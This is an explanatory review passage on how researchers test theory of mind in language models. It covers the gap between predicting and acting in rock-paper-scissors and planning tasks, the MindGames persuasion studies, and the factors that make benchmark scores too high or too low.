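Researchers can inspect the activations of only some models, so most claims about theory of mind still depend on test scores. Several steps lie between "the model answered correctly" and "the model has theory of mind", and each needs its own evidence:

1. **The model is reliable.** It scores well above chance on a large test and gets all the related questions about a story right.
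2. **Its answers depend on what the characters know or believe.** It succeeds on new stories with matched versions and controls that make shortcuts fail.
3. **It can do this in general.** Its success carries over to other plots, wordings and answer formats.
4. **It uses what it has worked out.** It takes a character's beliefs into account when nobody asks about them, both in its judgements and in its own actions.
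5. **It reasons in the right way.** Evidence from inside the model shows how it gets from the story to the belief.

Researchers disagree about how much of this list the phrase "has theory of mind" covers.

### Matching behaviour and matching computation

Hu and colleagues trace much of the disagreement to two meanings of the phrase. Suppose a person sees someone's actions A and infers a mental state M by some method f, while a model infers M′ from the same actions by a method f′:

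M = f(A), M′ = f′(A).

Behaviour matching requires only that the model give the same answers as people (M′ = M). Computation matching also requires that it reach those answers in the same way (f′ = f). A still stronger claim is that people and the model both use something like a theory of how beliefs and desires cause actions, and work backward from an action to its likely causes.

Suppose Ann is looking for her key and opens a box. A reader can infer that she believes the key is in the box, because that belief would explain why she opened it. A model could give the same answer from the rule "people believe a thing is in whatever they open". If Ann already has the key in her hand when she opens the box, the rule gives the wrong answer, but reasoning about why she opened it still gives the right one.

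This distinction explains how researchers can reach opposite conclusions from the same data. Claims that models have theory of mind rest mostly on scores that match people's, while claims that they lack it rest mostly on altered stories, such as Ullman's, which are meant to reveal that models use a different method from people. Both sides can be right about a model that does well on standard stories and badly on altered ones.

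Hu and colleagues prefer computation matching because nobody can test every situation in which people use theory of mind. Someone who knows a model's method can predict what it will do in situations that no test covers. But psychologists don't agree on which method people use. Some think people simulate what they would do themselves, and others think people link visible cues directly to mental states.

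It is also unclear why a model must use the same method as people. A calculator multiplies reliably using a different one. The method matters mainly as evidence of whether success will carry over to new cases, and a model could have a general method that differs from ours.

### Predicting people and adapting to them

A person who expects an opponent in rock-paper-scissors to play rock will play paper. Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2024) argue in *Position* that we can't assume a language model will do the same. They distinguish "literal" theory of mind, the ability to predict what others will do, from "functional" theory of mind, the ability to adapt to them. They say most tests measure only prediction.

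In their simplest experiment, models played 100 rounds of rock, paper, scissors against a partner who made the same move every time. A win scored 1, a draw 0 and a loss −1. The researchers measured regret:

regret per round = (best possible total − actual total) / number of rounds.

A player who wins every round has a regret of 0. One who plays all three moves equally often averages 0 points, so their regret is 1.

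| Player | Partner's moves predicted | Regret if it had acted on its predictions | Actual regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 96.8% | 0.05 | 0.97 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 96.7% | 0.05 | 0.54 |
| DeepSeek-R1, 32B distilled version | 63.7% | 0.54 | 0.07 |
| Simple learning program | 97.4% | 0.04 | 0.08 |

Llama 2 predicted nearly every move but played little better than a player choosing at random. The DeepSeek model, which reasons before answering, played very well but predicted poorly. It played much worse (a regret of 0.91) against a partner that responded to its moves.

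Some researchers would defend Llama's equal mix of the three moves, because no opponent can exploit it. Riemer and colleagues reply that this strategy misses easy wins against people and imperfect AI systems, and that models increasingly deal with both.

The experiment clearly shows that a model's choices can be inconsistent with its predictions, but it is weaker evidence about theory of mind. The simple program only counted past moves, which is enough to predict a partner who always plays rock. Llama 3 70B still had a regret of 0.24 when the prompt included the partner's next move, so part of its difficulty must have been in choosing the winning reply rather than in understanding the partner.

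*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, calls the problem a "knowing-doing gap", a name that would also fit the SimpleToM results.

### Noticing that beliefs matter

A model has to notice that someone's beliefs matter before it can adapt to them. Wagner and colleagues argue that most tests don't measure this step because the question already identifies the relevant beliefs. For example, "Where does Bob think Alice thinks the key is?" specifies whose beliefs to consider and in what order.

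To check this, they asked models to state the order (the number of levels of belief involved) of each of 100 questions from Hi-ToM and 100 from FANToM. With chain of thought, GPT-4o was right about all the Hi-ToM questions and 92% of the FANToM ones. It scored the same without the stories, so it could work out the order from the wording of the questions alone.

Wagner and colleagues conclude that these benchmarks are hard because of the inferences they require, not because models fail to recognize that beliefs matter. But a model can count the verbs in a question without following every link in the chain of beliefs. HOPTOM's questions also name every character in the chain, yet models often stopped before reaching the end of it.

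The experiment shows that we can't tell from these scores whether a model would consider someone's beliefs unprompted. For example, a user might ask for the quickest route to a shop without knowing that it has closed down. The request doesn't mention a belief, but a helpful answer depends on noticing that the user thinks the shop is still open. A model can also reason too much about beliefs. According to Wagner and colleagues, reasoning too deeply about a cooperative partner can lead to false suspicions of harm.

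### MindGames: finding out what someone knows and wants

In *Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?*, Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2025) tested whether models would look for this kind of information and use it. In their game, MindGames, a persuader tries to get a target to choose one of three policy proposals. Each proposal affects three things, such as public trust in AI, which makes nine facts in all. The persuader knows all nine, but the target knows only five.

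Suppose the persuader wants proposal A and the target currently prefers C. The persuader can win by revealing one effect of A that the target likes and one effect of C that it dislikes. If the persuader also reveals B's advantages, the target will choose B instead. The persuader therefore fails if it tells the target everything, and also if it tells the target only about A.

The target is a scripted program. It answers honestly when asked what it knows or wants but volunteers nothing, and rhetoric has no effect on it. In the main condition, the persuader can't see the target's knowledge and preferences, so it has to ask. In the control condition, the persuader sees them from the start. The control still requires planning but very little inference about the target's mind.

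The table includes o3, a later model that the same team tested in *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2026):

| Persuader | Hidden | Revealed |
|---|---|---|
| People | 29% | 22% |
| o1-preview | about 18% | 78% |
| o3 | 6% | 65% |

A persuader who revealed six facts at random would win 7.5% of the time. Neither model did reliably better than 10%, the researchers' generous threshold for chance. The 18% comes from the 11-point gap that the 2025 paper reports between people and o1-preview, although another figure in the paper implies about 10%.

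o1-preview failed mainly because it asked too few questions. Its first message revealed 2.3 facts on average, compared with 0.5 for people. When the researchers made it choose on each turn between asking a question and revealing a fact, it won 80% of games, about as many as in the control condition. It won 60% when the prompt included a record of a perfect game. These variants had only 20 games each, but they suggest that o1-preview could use the target's answers once it had them.

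People's results were modest too. Some of the 124 participants never won and others won every time. As a group, they did no better when they could see the target's knowledge and preferences. Players have to track up to 17 pieces of information, and Moore and colleagues suspect that many participants had trouble understanding the instructions.

#### Persuading people instead of a program

The 2026 study also included games with human targets in place of the program. When the targets played an assigned role, o3 won 51% of the hidden games and human persuaders won 34%. When the targets followed their own preferences, o3 won 43% and human persuaders won 37%. Neither difference was statistically significant, and after many exclusions each percentage is based on only 23 to 57 games.

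In the role-play games, o3 asked an average of 0.4 questions when the target's mind was hidden. Its messages would have won over the scripted program in 2% of those games. People may have been easier to persuade than the program because they volunteered information or went along with the persuader when agreeing did them no harm. Success at persuading people is therefore poor evidence of theory of mind, since a model can succeed without finding out what they know or want.

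### Newer models and a different planning test

There seem to be no MindGames results for models released in 2026. The closest recent evidence comes from *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues, 2026), which tested GPT-5 and other models from 2025 and earlier. It turned ExploreToM's stories into planning tasks in which the model receives a goal, such as making Liam believe that the coffee machine is in the kitchen when it is really in the lobby. The model can do this by letting Liam see the machine in the kitchen, sending him out of the room and then moving it.

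For each goal, the researchers also wrote a story in which the goal comes true and asked the model questions about it. These are the results for the 440 tasks that involved false beliefs:

| Model | Answered every question correctly | Achieved the goal by acting |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 77% | 80% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81% | 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 81% | 36% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84% | 34% |

The four models answered questions almost equally well, but their success at acting ranged from 34% to 80%. The model with the best question score was the worst at acting. This supports Riemer and colleagues' main point with a task that depends much more on beliefs than rock, paper, scissors does.

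The researchers could infer little from GPT-5's wrong answers about what it could do. It achieved 74 of the 102 goals for which it had failed the corresponding questions.

GPT-5 was the only model to do better than people, but its success varied more between settings such as a hospital and a wedding. Slater and colleagues also don't rule out shortcuts. The characters always go where the model sends them, and their beliefs follow from what they see, so the model never has to ask them what they think. GPT-5's success therefore doesn't show that newer models have overcome o3's difficulty in MindGames.

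### What can make a score too high

In *Language Models Might Not Understand You* (Getachew and Saparov, 2025), GPT-4 and DeepSeek-R1 both scored 100% on a standard Sally-Anne story. On randomly generated stories with the same number of events, they scored 75% and 87%. Familiarity with the standard story from training probably explains some of the difference, but the new stories may also be harder, because characters move between several rooms and the question is about where one character thinks another is.

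Hu and colleagues describe a form of this problem that they call "training away". Researchers publish a test story that a model fails, and the company then trains the model on it. The model now passes, although its general method hasn't changed. Outsiders can't check for this in a closed model that keeps changing, so Hu and colleagues recommend testing open models whose parameters stay fixed.

Even when a story is new, a model may be able to guess the right answer from general knowledge. If Anne leaves a fork in the kitchen and Sally moves it to the bedroom, a model might say that Anne will look in the kitchen just because forks are usually there. Testers can detect this shortcut by swapping the two rooms.

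A high score in one answer format is weak evidence of how a model will score in another. Mixtral correctly predicted 97% of its partner's moves when Riemer and colleagues took the prediction directly from its next-word probabilities, 60% when they posed the prediction as a question, and 34% when it reasoned first. Using multiple choice can change scores just as much, as it did for Claude Opus 5.5 on HOPTOM.

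When a language model does the grading, it can raise a score by accepting vague answers or lower one by making mistakes. In MindGames, GPT-4o decides whether each message asks a question or reveals a fact. If it misses a question, the target gives a stock reply and the persuader gets no information. Moore and colleagues checked the classifications by hand but still list such errors among the possible reasons for o3's failure.

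The human scores used for comparison are weak baselines. A model described as "better than people" did better than the people in the study. Getachew and Saparov's human score of 96% comes from 12 students. Slater and colleagues recruited 40 people online, excluded anyone who failed two simple tasks, and had only one person attempt each task. Screening tends to raise human scores, while low motivation and confusing interfaces tend to lower them.

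### What can make a score too low

Some FANToM questions are ambiguous. Wagner and colleagues point out that they ask what a character believes about an event when the correct answer is that the character has no belief about it. The wording implies that the character does have one.

In an example story from Hu and colleagues, a hard drive "confusingly" has the wrong label. That word leads readers to expect that someone will be confused, even though an engineer's boss then tells her what is on the drive. Readers also assume that a writer mentions a detail for a reason, so a label can seem more important on the page than when an experimenter acts out the story with dolls.

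**Memory load.** Many of Getachew and Saparov's stories have 100 events. DeepSeek-R1 often gave no answer because it used up its available text while trying to reconstruct the story. To separate memory from reasoning about beliefs, the researchers used matched questions like these:

- *Belief:* Where does Bob think Charlie thinks Alice is?
- *Control:* When Bob and Charlie were in the same room as Alice, where did she go?

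Every model got more control questions right than belief questions, including GPT-5.4 and the Qwen 3.5 models, all from 2026. GPT-5.4 scored only nine percentage points higher than GPT-4 on the belief questions. Story length can't fully explain the gap between control and belief scores, since both questions have the same answer and come from the same story. However, the control question specifies which event to look for, while the belief question requires the model to work that out, so the control removes some of the reasoning as well as the need to track beliefs.

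Low scores with direct prompting may greatly understate what a model can do when it reasons first, as they did on HOPTOM.

### People also use shortcuts

Defenders of the models can point out that people fail many of the same tests. Adults struggled with deeply nested questions that blocked most shortcuts, and with some of the altered Sally-Anne stories. Moore and colleagues note that a person can pass the original Sally-Anne test with the rule "people look for things where they last saw them". If using a shortcut shows that a model lacks theory of mind, it should show the same about a person.

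Defenders can add that psychologists once underestimated children in this way. Hu and colleagues cite studies in which young children who would fail a standard test showed some theory of mind on a less demanding version.

Critics can reply that people and models may fail for different reasons. Deep nesting and long stories strain a person's memory, but GPT-3.5 failed on a short story in which the character, Sam, couldn't read the misleading label. Adults also show theory of mind every day in how they deal with one another, so nobody relies on a single test to decide that they have it. A person who can say what a friend believes will usually act accordingly, whereas a model's answers predict its actions much less reliably.

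That last contrast is plausible, but the evidence is incomplete. Slater and colleagues didn't give people the question version of their task, so nobody knows how well people's answers would have predicted their actions. Young children also show a gap between understanding and action, since many who understood Bobby's mistake about the kitten and the skunk still didn't adjust his punishment.

The comparison with people shows that it is unreasonable to require a model never to use a shortcut, but a model with a human-like score may not have the same ability as a person. To find out whether the abilities match, researchers would need to compare the errors people and models make on the same items, and whether each can act on the answers they give.

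### Which claims the results support

| Result | Claim it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| High score on well-known false-belief stories | The model can complete a familiar kind of story | Whether it considers beliefs at all |
| High joint accuracy on new stories with true-belief versions | It can work out simple beliefs in stories of that kind | Other plots and formats |
| Consistent answers about who knows a fact, across several formats | It keeps track of who has learned what | Whether it uses this without being asked |
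| High score on nested questions that block shortcuts and need a different event for each step | It can answer nested questions of that order | Whether it works out each step in turn |
| Correct applied answers without a reminder | It takes beliefs into account when nobody mentions them | Whether it would do so in its own actions |
| Success only with a reminder, a filtered story or a set procedure | It can carry out the steps when someone else organises them | Whether it can organise them itself |
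| Success at producing a chosen belief in someone by acting | It can plan around beliefs when it knows what each person sees | Whether it can discover hidden beliefs |
| Success when it must ask what a scripted target knows and wants | It can find out about another mind and plan accordingly | Less controlled situations |
| Success at persuading people | It is persuasive | Whether theory of mind had anything to do with it |
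| A change to the model's activations changes its answer as predicted | That part of the model affects the answer | Other tasks and other models |
| Failure on one wording or with direct prompting | It is unreliable under those conditions | Whether it has the ability under better ones |
| Failure on belief questions but success on matched controls | Memory alone doesn't explain the failure | Which part of the reasoning went wrong |
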